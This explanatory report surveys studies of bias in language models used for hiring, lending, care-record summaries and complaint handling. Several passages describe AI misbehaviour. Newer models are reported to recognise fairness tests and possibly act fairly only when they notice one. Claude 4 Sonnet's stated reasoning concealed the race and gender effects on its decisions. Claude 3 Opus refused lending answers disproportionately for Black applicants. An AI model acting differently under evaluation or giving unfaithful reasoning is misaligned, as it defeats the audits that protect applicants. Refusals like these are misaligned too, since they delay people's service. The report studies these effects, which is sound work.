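GPT-3.5's race gap is almost the same as the human gap of 2.1 points found in a 2022 experiment. Gao and colleagues call GPT-3.5's gap larger, but they compare it with the experiment's estimate of 1.6 points, which adjusts for employer and occupation.

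They suggest that alignment training explains the reversal, with developers first overcorrecting the bias in the training text and then coming closer to neutrality. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates, and they too suspected the training that follows the initial learning from text. But neither team varied the training to test this explanation. The claim of a reversal also depends on a single model from 2023. Wang and Wu (2024), in *JobFair*, had already found by mid-2024 that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry.

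Gao and colleagues also report that models that favour White names tend to favour male names, and they see this as a sign of a common cause. But this pattern also depends on GPT-3.5. Among the other twelve models with results for both race and gender, the correlation between the two gaps is about zero.

The test was much simpler than real screening. The researchers gave the models the firm, job title, location and date of each posting, but no description of the work. The models answered in one word, with the step-by-step reasoning that newer models can do switched off. Names were the only signal of race. Most of the models were small, cheap versions, but a vendor that processes millions of résumés might well choose one.

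### GPT-3.5's answers under the two legal ideas

GPT-3.5 gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs, or 5.8 per cent. In 953 of these pairs it said yes only to the White-coded name, and in 443 only to the Black-coded name. If race made no difference, the 1,396 pairs would split about evenly, with 698 each way. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

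Here b and c are the numbers of pairs that differed in each direction. By convention, a result above 3.84 is statistically significant, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Disparate treatment depends on how the model treated each individual. In 953 pairs, a candidate with a Black-coded name lost a callback that an otherwise identical candidate got. Race probably doesn't explain all of these, because names also differ in length, spelling and familiarity. If those other differences change the outcome equally often in each direction, they account for about 443 of the 953, which leaves about 510 that reflect race. A real applicant has no identical candidate to compare with, so they could not tell whether race or something else about their name was the reason they got no callback.

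The impact ratio, by contrast, does not suggest disparate impact. An overall callback rate of 91 per cent and a gap of 2.12 points imply rates of about 92.1 per cent for White-coded names and 89.9 per cent for Black-coded names. The ratio is 89.9/92.1, or about 0.98, well above the threshold of 0.8.

One reason is that GPT-3.5 accepted almost everyone. It rejected 10.1 per cent of candidates with Black-coded names and 7.9 per cent of those with White-coded names. The first group was rejected about a quarter more often, but the four-fifths rule compares only acceptance rates, and their ratio was 0.98. The same gap of 2.12 percentage points would fail the rule at any overall callback rate below about 9.5 per cent. At 5 per cent, the ratio would be 0.65. The gap might shrink in a stricter screen, but passing a lenient test doesn't guarantee that the model would pass when used by an employer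 that interviews one applicant in twenty.

None of the other models comes close to 0.8 on race. The lowest ratio is about 0.93, for Llama 3.1 8B, which called back applicants with White-coded names less often. On gender, Claude 3 Haiku called back about 22.1 per cent of men and 27.9 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.79, just below the 0.8 threshold.

US law protects those men as it protects women. On June 5, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a federal appeals court's rule that members of majority groups must meet a higher standard of evidence in Title VII claims, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*. The Court did not decide whether the claimant, a straight woman, had faced discrimination because of her sexual orientation, and sent the case back to the lower court. A man who sues over a screener that favours women now needs no stronger evidence than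 a woman would in the reverse case, so a vendor gains no legal safety from choosing a model whose bias runs against the majority.

### Race and gender combined

A test of race alone can miss a bias against part of a racial group. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew each candidate's experience, education and skills at random from realistic distributions and assigned a name at random. With so many résumés, the groups should be equally qualified on average, so any difference in average scores comes from the names.

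Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. Because Black women's higher scores offset Black men's lower ones, Black candidates as a whole scored only 0.07 points below White candidates, and a vendor that checked race alone would have found almost no difference.

Score differences of less than half a point can still affect who passes. At a threshold of 80, about 35 per cent of all candidates passed. Compared with White men, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass and Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely. If the four groups were equal in size, the impact ratio of Black men to Black women would be about 0.91.

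The researchers published a later version in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 that added four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), they report that all five models scored women higher and most scored Black men lower than White men.

### How the task changes the result

These results conflict with those of Gao and colleagues. GPT-3.5 favoured men when it had to answer yes or no, and women when it had to give a score. The age of the model can't explain that, but the cause is unclear because the two teams used different résumés and instructions, and possibly different versions of GPT-3.5. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé-screening studies of one version of ChatGPT that also conflict. In one, researchers found extensive racial and gender bias. In the other,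 researchers found neither, but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

Whether language models favour women or men can depend on the question they are asked. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave 120 real résumés under different names to older models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4. They asked separately whether to hire the candidate and how much to pay. The models were about 14 per cent more likely to hire women than men with the same résumés, but most offered women less money. The pay gap across all industries was under three cents on the dollar.

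An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, had models write more than two million emails telling applicants whether they had been accepted. The prompts included no résumé and didn't specify the outcome. Hispanic men generally had the lowest acceptance rates, but the order of the groups varied with the job and the wording of the prompt. Within each model, the highest and lowest group acceptance rates were 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points apart.

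The best-known evidence of bias against Black and female applicants comes from a different kind of tool. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) describes Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan's test of three models. HR Dive, a trade publication, reported that with 550 real résumés, the models favoured White-associated names 85 per cent of the time and female-associated names 11 per cent. They never favoured Black men's names over White men's.

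These tools turned each résumé and job description into a list of numbers and ranked the résumés by how closely the lists matched, rather than answering questions about them. Alignment training can leave a model's internal associations largely intact, which may be why this method showed the older pattern of bias so strongly, but nobody has tested that explanation. A vendor that uses a language model only to match résumés with jobs can't assume that recent results for chatbots apply to its product.

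### More realistic instructions

Tests with simple prompts can also miss a racial gap. Karvonen and Marks found that the company descriptions that brought out bias in a Mistral model did the same in leading commercial models. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash again favoured Black candidates, by 6 to 9 points in their yes-or-no answers, when the prompt included material from Meta. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir brought out bias in the same direction.

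The researchers tried each description with four instructions against discrimination, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. None worked reliably, and in some combinations the gap reached 15 points. In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, the decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's race or gender, yet the model's reasoning never mentioned either.

Editing the internal representations of open models to reduce bias also slightly lowered their scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points.

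The wording of the job advertisement, which the deployer usually writes, can also affect a model's ratings. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six small open models. Each model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend a job to a candidate. In one set of advertisements, half used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and the other half used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Women's average rating was 6.72 for the first kind and 7.53 for the second. Men's average rating rose less, from 6.85 to 7.11, and that rise could be due to chance.

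A second set compared welcoming language, such as a statement about equal opportunity, with phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". The exclusionary wording cut the average rating of Black candidates from 8.45 to 6.25 and that of White candidates from 7.16 to 6.16. White candidates had the lowest average under both wordings, so the exclusionary wording mostly removed the other groups' advantage, although the researchers call its effect a penalty for non-White candidates. Mistral was an exception, rating non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones under the exclusionary wording.

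These effects are probably larger than they would be in practice, because the prompts stated race or gender outright and gave the models no other information about the candidate. The models were also asked to recommend jobs to people, as a job board does, rather than to screen applicants.

A human reviewer may not correct a biased recommendation. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment by Wilson and others in which 528 people screened résumés with help from simulated AI that favoured candidates of certain races. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time.

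### Scoring one candidate or ranking several

Some tools score each applicant separately, while others rank applicants against each other. These rankings can differ sharply between models. In *FAIRE* (2025), a test of résumé evaluations, GPT-4o-mini gave Black candidates an average rank of 1.7 and White candidates 3.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reversed the order, giving Black candidates 2.9 and White candidates 2.0.

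Rankings also depend on the order in which candidates are listed. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman from a mixed-gender pair 54.8 per cent of the time, but it chose whichever candidate was in its favoured position 92.8 per cent of the time. A researcher who always lists the woman second could easily mistake the effect of position for gender bias.

The position that models favour varies. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) showed four open models pairs of résumés in which one candidate was clearly better qualified. All four chose the stronger candidate more often when their résumé came second. When it came first, two of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra, chose the weaker candidate more than half the time.

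An order effect could become discriminatory if the order is linked to a protected trait. For example, an employer that enters applicants alphabetically might disadvantage ethnic groups whose surnames cluster in one part of the alphabet. The employer would also struggle to justify the result, because the order of the files is unrelated to what the job requires. Some models' decisions also fail to reflect the job's requirements when they assess one candidate at a time. In the same study, MiniMax-M3 shortlisted a software engineer every time, even after the researchers had removed three required qualifications from the résumé.

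### The newest large models

The most careful test of recent large models, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found almost no effect of names. It covered five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. Each model rated candidates from 1 to 5, decided whether to shortlist them, and ranked them in groups of four. In hiring, none of the twelve planned comparisons by race or gender was significant after correction for the number of tests. The models rated candidates with Black-coded names 0.05 points higher than those with White-coded names, and shortlisted them 0.2 percentage points less often, from a base of 56 per cent. Even at the far end of the margin of error, the shortlisting gap corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.99.

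The researchers also checked whether the models recognised that they were being tested. When four candidates differed only in name, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. They may treat candidates equally only when they notice a test. However, the ties may simply reflect identical qualifications, since the models also ranked candidates equal when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood.

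To make their fairness test less obvious, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed candidates of different quality and balanced the names across many groups. The models then described the request as a fairness test only 2 per cent of the time, and still showed no clear racial preference. After collecting more rankings, they could rule out an average penalty for Black-coded names of more than about 0.05 places, compared with the 0.11 places a candidate gained by being listed first.

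Most of these runs had reasoning switched off. When the researchers turned it on for two models, the small ratings advantage for Black-coded names shrank from 0.075 to 0.009 points, so the lack of reasoning probably did not hide a larger bias.

However, the prompts were minimal, with no company description and no instruction to accept only the best candidates. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet had also looked fair under simple prompts before Karvonen and Marks added such details. The results are good evidence that a name alone has little effect on these newer models, but they don't show whether the same is true in a vendor's finished product.

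A fair average can also hide large differences between individuals. Roy and colleagues tested surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the constitution protects, and found no significant overall effect on scores. But when a résumé for an IT job lacked two required qualifications, GPT-OSS-120B scored it 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. Both names scored 85 with the full résumé. The researchers picked such examples after seeing the results, and some went the other way. The examples therefore show that a model with no average gap can still reject one person and accept another because of a surname, but not that it is biased against a caste.

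### Age and disability

The evidence on age, which is central to a case like Whitlock's, is much weaker. *BiasLab* (2026) describes a test in which ten models rated their agreement with statements such as "Organizations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older workers", and with the same statements reversed. Nine of the ten leaned toward older workers, mostly by small margins. But the test didn't include résumés, and a model whose ratings favor older workers can still give a low score to someone whose experience dates from the 1990s.

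A paired test for age would be easy to run, for example by changing the graduation year and the dates of earlier jobs. But the researcher would have to decide whether to give the older candidate more experience, as most older candidates have. If the older candidate has more experience, the two candidates are no longer equally qualified. Otherwise, the older candidate's résumé has unexplained years, and the test partly measures the model's response to those.

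Karvonen and Marks cite a 2025 study by Kamruzzaman and Kim that found bias against candidates who disclosed a disability. Whitlock disclosed nothing, and her résumé shows only a fourteen-month gap. A test that adds a statement about disability would not show how a screener treats that gap.

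## Evidence from lending and public services

A résumé screener can reject an applicant on its own, but in lending and public services a language model more often helps with a decision that a person or an older scoring system formally makes. It reads bank statements, summarises case files, answers applicants' questions or drafts a recommendation. Bias at this stage can still change the outcome, and researchers have measured some large effects, especially when a model reads foreign names or an application that states the borrower's race. But nearly all of this evidence comes from invented or altered cases, and none of the studies below followed a real person's application through a deployed tool to a decision.

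### How bias in the paperwork reaches the decision

In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2024) test language models as loan underwriters, but they acknowledge that letting such models make lending decisions is not standard practice. Loan officers do use assistants built on these models to check documents. An officer might ask whether the payroll deposits in a bank statement match the employer on the application, or which deposits are unusually large.

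Suppose an applicant earns $5,000 a month, including $500 from a client with an Arabic name, and pays $2,100 a month on debts. The debt-to-income ratio is 2,100/5,000, or 42 per cent, which is below the lender's limit of 45 per cent. The assistant flags the client's payments as possibly foreign, and the officer leaves them out until the applicant can document them. The ratio is now 2,100/4,500, or 46.7 per cent, and the lender's scoring system rejects the loan. The scoring system receives no names, and a paired test of that system alone would find no difference in treatment because the tester would enter the same income for both applicants.

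A summary can skew a human decision in a similar way, since a busy official may read the summary and not the file.

### Summaries of care records

Some care organisations in the US and the UK already use language models to summarise long case notes. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested such summaries for gender bias using real notes from a London local authority, in which social workers described older people's needs between 2010 and 2020. Rickman used Llama 3 to write a second version of each note with the person's gender swapped, and kept 617 pairs whose two versions matched sentence by sentence. Two models from 2024, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, and two from 2019, BART and T5, then summarised both versions of each note.

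Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences. Gemma used about 5 per cent more words about physical health for men than for women, and 8 per cent more about mental health. The word "complex" appeared 167 times in its summaries about men and 105 times in those about women, and "unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women. In one pair of summaries, Gemma described an 84-year-old man who lived alone and had a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package. It described the woman in the other version as also living alone, but independent and able to manage her personal care.

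Gemma's summaries were also more positive in tone about women. A positive tone would help a job applicant, but councils allocate care by need, so a positive summary could lead to a woman getting less care. A vendor that checks only whether its tool's summaries are more negative about one group could therefore be wrong about which group is harmed.

Most of the differences came from what the models left out. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a diagnosis that was not in the notes. A social worker can check a diagnosis in a summary against the file, but has no particular reason to look for one that the summary leaves out.

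Rickman argues that such summaries could affect how quickly people get care and how much they get, but did not measure either. Social workers also assess people in person, which should correct some of the first impression a summary gives. The size of Gemma's bias is a poor guide to current products because the notes were at most 500 words long, whereas real care records can span decades, and both newer models were small by today's standards. The difference between Gemma and Llama 3 matters more, because a council that bought two similar-looking tools in 2024 could have got a gender gap from one and none from the other.

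### Deposits from people with non-English names

Recent large models can also treat people differently when they read financial documents. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from questions that loan officers had put to an assistant already in use. The researchers matched the test's synthetic bank statements to statistics from 300 real ones. Tidalwave, a mortgage software vendor, helped fund the work, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of seven models, scored 80.8 per cent on F1, the accuracy measure used earlier for identifying ethnicity.

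To test for bias, the researchers added a deposit to a statement, labelled as an ACH credit (a transfer through an American payment network). They varied only the sender's name, then asked the seven models which deposits, if any, could be of foreign origin. On average, the models flagged 15.7 per cent of deposits from people with English names and 74.0 per cent of those from people with non-English names.

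The models flagged 92.4 per cent of names written in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, but only 52.9 per cent of the same names in Latin letters and 46.4 per cent of Spanish and French names. American bank statements normally print names in Latin letters, so the two lower figures are probably closer to what applicants would face. GPT-5.5 flagged no name written in Latin letters, whatever its origin, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged at least 90 per cent of non-English names in any script and 40 per cent of English ones.

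The test used only ten names per language, and its question asked what "could" be foreign, which can lead a model to include doubtful cases. Even so, the 58-point gap is far larger than any in the hiring tests. Deleting the applicant's own name would not remove the gap, because it concerns the name of the person who sent the money. That name can act as a proxy for national origin when an applicant's relatives or clients share the applicant's foreign background.

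Toles and colleagues reduced the gap by having each model rate its confidence in every transaction from 1 to 5, according to how many assumptions it had to make, and discarding those rated below 5. The average gap fell from 58.3 to 33.1 points, and GPT-5.5's disappeared. Six of the seven models also became more accurate overall, so a lender using this method would not usually have to give up accuracy for fairness.

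Asking a model the same question again is less likely to help. When Gemini got one version of a benchmark question wrong, it was 10.7 times as likely to fail a second version with different documents as when it got the first one right. This suggests a systematic error that a loan officer would see in file after file.

Some payment methods also changed the answers. On questions unrelated to foreign transfers, Gemini picked out payments through informal networks such as *hawala*, which many migrant workers use, 23.2 points more often than payments through formal non-US services. Claude picked them out 7.1 points less often.

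### Mortgage recommendations and the applicant's race

Drafting a recommendation puts the model closer to the decision. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) tested that role in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (latest full version August 2025). They took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining two races (Black and White) with three credit scores (640, 715 and 790). GPT-4 Turbo recommended whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

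The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for identical White ones. To give a sense of scale, the researchers compared this with the effect of credit scores. A rise of 61 points in the score increased approvals by 4.3 percentage points, so the racial gap was worth about

(8.5 / 4.3) × 61 ≈ 120 points of credit score.

The model also set Black applicants' interest rates 35 *basis points* (0.35 percentage points) higher. The gaps were widest for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points and the rate gap was 47 basis points. On an average loan, that rate gap would cost a Black borrower about $35,700 in extra interest over 30 years.

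Here too, the disparity is hard to see in the impact ratio. The model approved 91 per cent of applications overall, which implies that it approved about 95 per cent of White applicants and 87 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.91. But it rejected Black applicants nearly three times as often as White applicants.

Lenders rarely tell an underwriting tool the applicant's race, so Bowen and colleagues repeated the test with names and cities instead. They also added one sentence to the original instructions, telling the model to use no bias in its decision.

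| What the model received | Approval gap (percentage points) | Interest rate gap (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 | 35 |
| Race stated, with the instruction to use no bias | About 0 | 14 |
| A distinctively Black or White name | 1.3 | 10 |
| The city with the largest or smallest Black share of residents in its state | No clear gap | 6 |

The gaps from names are much smaller and are the better guide to ordinary use. They may partly be a response to income or class, which names can signal as well as race.

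A single sentence worked here, which seems to conflict with the hiring experiments, where Karvonen and Marks found instructions against discrimination unreliable. One likely reason is that Bowen and colleagues tested the sentence on applications that stated the applicant's race. A model can easily ignore a line that reads "Race: Black", but it may not detect the influence of a name or a company description. The exact wording also mattered, as an instruction to comply with fair lending law removed only about 70 per cent of the approval gap and 30 per cent of the rate gap.

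Eight models available in April 2024, from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, all set higher interest rates for Black applicants when the application stated race. The gap in approval rates varied more between models, partly because the two Llama 3 models approved almost everyone. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for nearly all White applicants but for only 74 per cent of Black applicants. It often refused on the grounds that race should play no part in lending, but in a working product these refusals could leave Black applicants waiting longer than White applicants.

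In the same experiment, GPT-4 Turbo approved 70-year-olds 1.6 percentage points less often than 30-year-olds and set their interest rates 17 basis points higher. This is one of the few direct measurements of age bias in this field. The experiment showed no significant difference between men and women.

Bowen and colleagues used 1,000 loans that real lenders had approved in 2022 to test whether GPT-4 Turbo was using race as a proxy for risk. Black and White borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often, and the lenders had charged them similar interest rates after allowing for credit risk. GPT-4 Turbo also set similar rates when it was not given the borrower's race. When race was included, its rates were 43 basis points higher for Black borrowers than for White borrowers with similar credit, according to slides that Bowen and colleagues prepared for a conference in January 2026. The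 higher rates therefore had no visible basis in repayment, although 1,000 loans are too few to rule out a small difference in risk.

Human lenders are an imperfect baseline too. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, attributes most racial differences in denials to observable risk factors, leaving a gap of 1 to 2 percentage points. At least some of that gap is due to risk factors that the researchers could not observe directly. The 1.3-point gap that Bowen and colleagues found using names is about the same size, but their applications were otherwise identical, so hidden differences in finances could not explain it.

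### Interest rates from open models

Banks that want to keep customer data in-house may prefer a model they can run on their own computers. Cook and Kazinnik (latest draft June 2025) tested five such models from 2024 on 197 simulated mortgage applicants. One prompt gave only the applicant's credit score and race, and another added income, loan amount and debt ratios. A third kept the full profile but replaced race with a university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, which has very few Black students.

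The table gives the average extra interest rate, in basis points, for the Black applicant or the Howard graduate. A negative figure means the other applicant paid more.

| Model | Credit score and race | Full profile and race | Full profile and university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | 12 |
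| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 12 |

Simple tests can be misleading. Given only a credit score, Command R strongly favoured Black applicants, but given a realistic profile, it charged them more. Llama's larger model also became more biased with more information, while its smaller one became much less biased. With the full profile and race stated, four of the five gaps exceeded the 6.5 basis points that a 2022 study by Popick found among human lenders after similar controls. The university test is harder to interpret because Brigham Young is a Mormon university, so its name signals religion as well as race.

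Giving the model a persona also changed the results. When the prompt included only a credit score and race, Mistral charged Black applicants 31 basis points more if Cook and Kazinnik told it that it was a White loan officer, and 37 less if they said it was a Black one. With a full applicant profile, it charged Black applicants 14 points more as a White officer and 7 more as a Black one. A vendor might give its tool a persona to set its tone without suspecting that this could affect prices.

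Cook and Kazinnik doubt that telling a model to be fair is enough, because the instruction may hide the model's bias without removing it. They instead adjusted the models' internal representations, much as Karvonen and Marks did for hiring, and cut the rate gaps by a third on average and by up to 70 per cent.

All of these models are at least two years old. Tripathy and Buckmann's results for the newer Gemma 3 suggest that a name alone may now have less effect on approvals, but their test did not cover interest rates, where the older models were most consistently biased.

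### Dialect

Banks and public bodies also receive letters, complaints and statements in people's own words, and the way a person writes can signal race, class or education. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) started much of the current research on this. The researchers gave twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race. In one set, the two tweets in each pair had the same meaning. The researchers measured which adjectives, jobs and verdicts each model associated with the writer.

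The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they chose conviction 68.7 per cent of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7 per cent of the time for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English. Courts do not decide cases this way, so these figures are evidence that the models associate African American English with harsher outcomes, but they cannot be used to predict real sentences.

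Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-4's strongest associations with African Americans were all positive when they asked about the group directly, but all negative when they gave it text in African American English. Training on human feedback had improved the direct answers but left the response to dialect largely unchanged, probably because the training examples covered open racism but not dialect.

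Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond American models and beyond race. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) describes a test of ten models from several parts of the world. All ten associated speakers of African American English with more negative traits in a test about roommates, and nine did so in a test about neighbours. The same bias could appear in a tenant-screening tool, but these tests measured attitudes, not rental decisions. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports negative associations in nearly all the models tested, and similar bias in their decisions. Naming the dialect usually had a stronger effect than writing in it, whereas Hofmann and colleagues found the opposite for race. Developers have trained models to speak carefully about African Americans, but probably not about speakers of German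 dialects, which may explain the difference.

### Financial complaints

A bank could use a model to sort customer complaints and suggest a remedy. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested whether the customer's writing style affects the remedy suggested. Two language models rewrote real complaints from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's public database, with instructions to keep every fact. Each complaint was rewritten in 36 styles, which stood for combinations of age, education, social class and place. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev (a model that gives a probability for each option) then chose between no action, a correction without payment, and a payment.

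In the main test of 1,000 complaints, writing styles associated with older, college-educated and wealthier people did slightly better. The largest difference in the rate of monetary awards was 0.47 percentage points, between college and high-school styles with GPT-4o-mini, an impact ratio of 0.947. Changes to relevant facts moved the outcomes at least 49 times as much as the largest difference between styles, so the small differences don't mean the models simply ignored what people wrote.

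For an individual customer, the wording mattered far more than these averages suggest. GPT-4o-mini gave different monetary decisions to two versions of the same complaint 3.8 per cent of the time. That sounds rare, but the model awarded money to only 8.6 per cent of versions. In half of the mismatched pairs, the first version is the one that got the money, so the chance that a successful complaint would have failed in another style is about

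(3.8 / 2) / 8.6 ≈ 22 per cent.

For GPT-5-mini, the same calculation gives about 28 per cent. Most of this variation had little to do with the social group a style stood for, so it is more arbitrary than discriminatory. Some rewrites changed a fact despite instructions not to. Two other models checked a sample and flagged material changes in 3.3 and 11.7 per cent of versions, but the disagreements remained when Priest left out the flagged versions.

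Priest also had a model rewrite every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94 per cent and its class gap by 87 per cent, but it reversed Jev's gaps for age and education and did not make individual decisions more consistent. The plain versions were less emotional, so a bank that relied on them could miss signs of distress in a vulnerable customer. Priest therefore recommends keeping the original text for human review.

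A model generated the styles to imitate how older or less educated people write, and real letters may differ more. Priest did not test dialects, race, or English as a second language, so the small gaps do not contradict Hofmann and colleagues' findings.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The best-known case of discrimination by a public body's software predates language models. From the mid-2000s to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. For several of those years, a risk-scoring system helped select applications for checks, and it treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk. Officials reviewed the selected cases, but the system did not show them why a score was high. Officials often demanded that a family repay its entire benefit over a small paperwork error, and many families fell deep into debt.

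The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and that December the country's data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, partly for using nationality in a discriminatory way. Software was only part of the cause, since harsh repayment rules turned a mistaken suspicion into a ruinous bill. But one scoring system covered the whole country, so a parent it wrongly flagged could not apply elsewhere. Human review did not prevent the harm, because the reviewers started from a suspicion they could not check.

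### Experiments and deployed systems

Nothing comparable to the Dutch evidence exists in the language model studies above, which all stop before a real decision.

| Study | Real material | Invented or altered | Outcome not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickman | Case notes from one London authority | The gender in half the notes | The care people received |
| Toles and colleagues | Loan officers' questions, statistics from bank statements | The statements, deposits and names | Loan decisions |
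| Bowen and colleagues (main experiments) | 1,000 mortgage applications | Race, names, cities and credit scores | Decisions by a lender using the model |
| Cook and Kazinnik | Averages from past applications | All 197 applicants | Decisions by a lender using the model |
| Priest | Customer complaints | The styles of writing | Remedies from a bank using the model |
| Hofmann and colleagues | Tweets | The jobs and trials | Real hiring or sentencing |

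None of the six studies tested a tool for deciding benefit claims, visas or police checks. Hofmann and colleagues' trials come closest to criminal justice, but they gave the models far less information than any court would have.

Regulators may be able to gather some of the missing evidence on mortgages. US lenders report applicants' race and the outcome of each application to the government, so a regulator could compare a lender's decisions by race before and after it adopted an assistant. However, the public version of those records omits credit scores and doesn't show whether a language model read the documents. A council could use its own care records, which list each person's gender, to check whether women's care packages shrank relative to men's after social workers began to rely on summaries.

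## When many employers rely on the same model

One grocery chain's rejection matters less to Whitlock if the next chain would judge her differently, as separate employers often do. In the 2022 experiment by Kline and colleagues, the callback gap between White and Black names varied widely from company to company, so an applicant turned away by one biased employer could still find a fair one. But if ten chains buy the same screener, and it deducts nine points for the gap in her employment, she loses those points at all ten, and a single error may shut her out of every job she applies for.

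*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows only one crop. Algorithmic monoculture may lead to *systemic rejection*, in which every organisation a person applies to rejects them. Sharing a vendor is common. Bommasani and colleagues report that by May 2023 over 60 per cent of the Fortune 100 used HireVue's hiring algorithms, as did eight of the ten largest US federal agencies. Even employers with different vendors may depend on the same foundation model.

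### How a more accurate algorithm can make hiring worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) began the formal argument in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. They model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of candidates, using an imperfect ranking. Each firm can rely on its own recruiter, whose mistakes are independent of the other recruiter's, or on an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

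The cost of sharing falls on the firm that hires second. Call the first firm's ranking σ, and suppose the second firm can either reuse σ or draw up its own equally accurate ranking, π. If it reuses σ, it gets σ's second choice. If it uses π, it gets π's first choice, unless the first firm has already hired that person. On average, the independent ranking gains the second firm

E[(π₁ − π₂) · 1(π₁ ≠ σ₁)]

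Here π₁ and π₂ are the values of the top two candidates in π, and σ₁ is the value of the top candidate in σ. The last term is 1 when the rankings have different top candidates and 0 otherwise. For some natural models of ranking errors the gain is positive, so choosing from a new ranking is worth more than taking the next candidate on the old one.

A much more accurate algorithm makes up for this loss. But Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, if the errors in the rankings meet two conditions, there is always some smaller advantage in accuracy at which both firms choose the algorithm but end up with worse hires than their own recruiters would have made. Neither firm can fix this alone, since each does better with the algorithm whatever the other does.

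This result is about the quality of the people hired. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention a common concern that a shared algorithm could lock particular applicants out of the market, but they do not model it. The loss in quality may also be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and finds no serious risk to overall welfare.

### Four million applications through one vendor

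The pymetrics records provide the first large-scale evidence of what happens to real applicants. They cover 4,197,168 applications that pymetrics screened, from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Harver has since acquired pymetrics, according to General (2026), in *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*.

An impact ratio calculated across all positions can miss disparate impact in one of them. Across all the applications, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.90 (52.5 against 58.3 per cent), which suggests little disparate impact, and researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported that no group fell below the four-fifths threshold. But suppose the model recommends 60 per cent of both groups for nine positions, and 60 per cent of White applicants and 30 per cent of Black applicants for a tenth. If each position has the same number of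 Black applicants, the overall ratio is 57/60 = 0.95, although the tenth position's ratio is 0.50.

Bommasani and colleagues therefore calculated the ratios for each position with at least 30 applicants who reported their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if its ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
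| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
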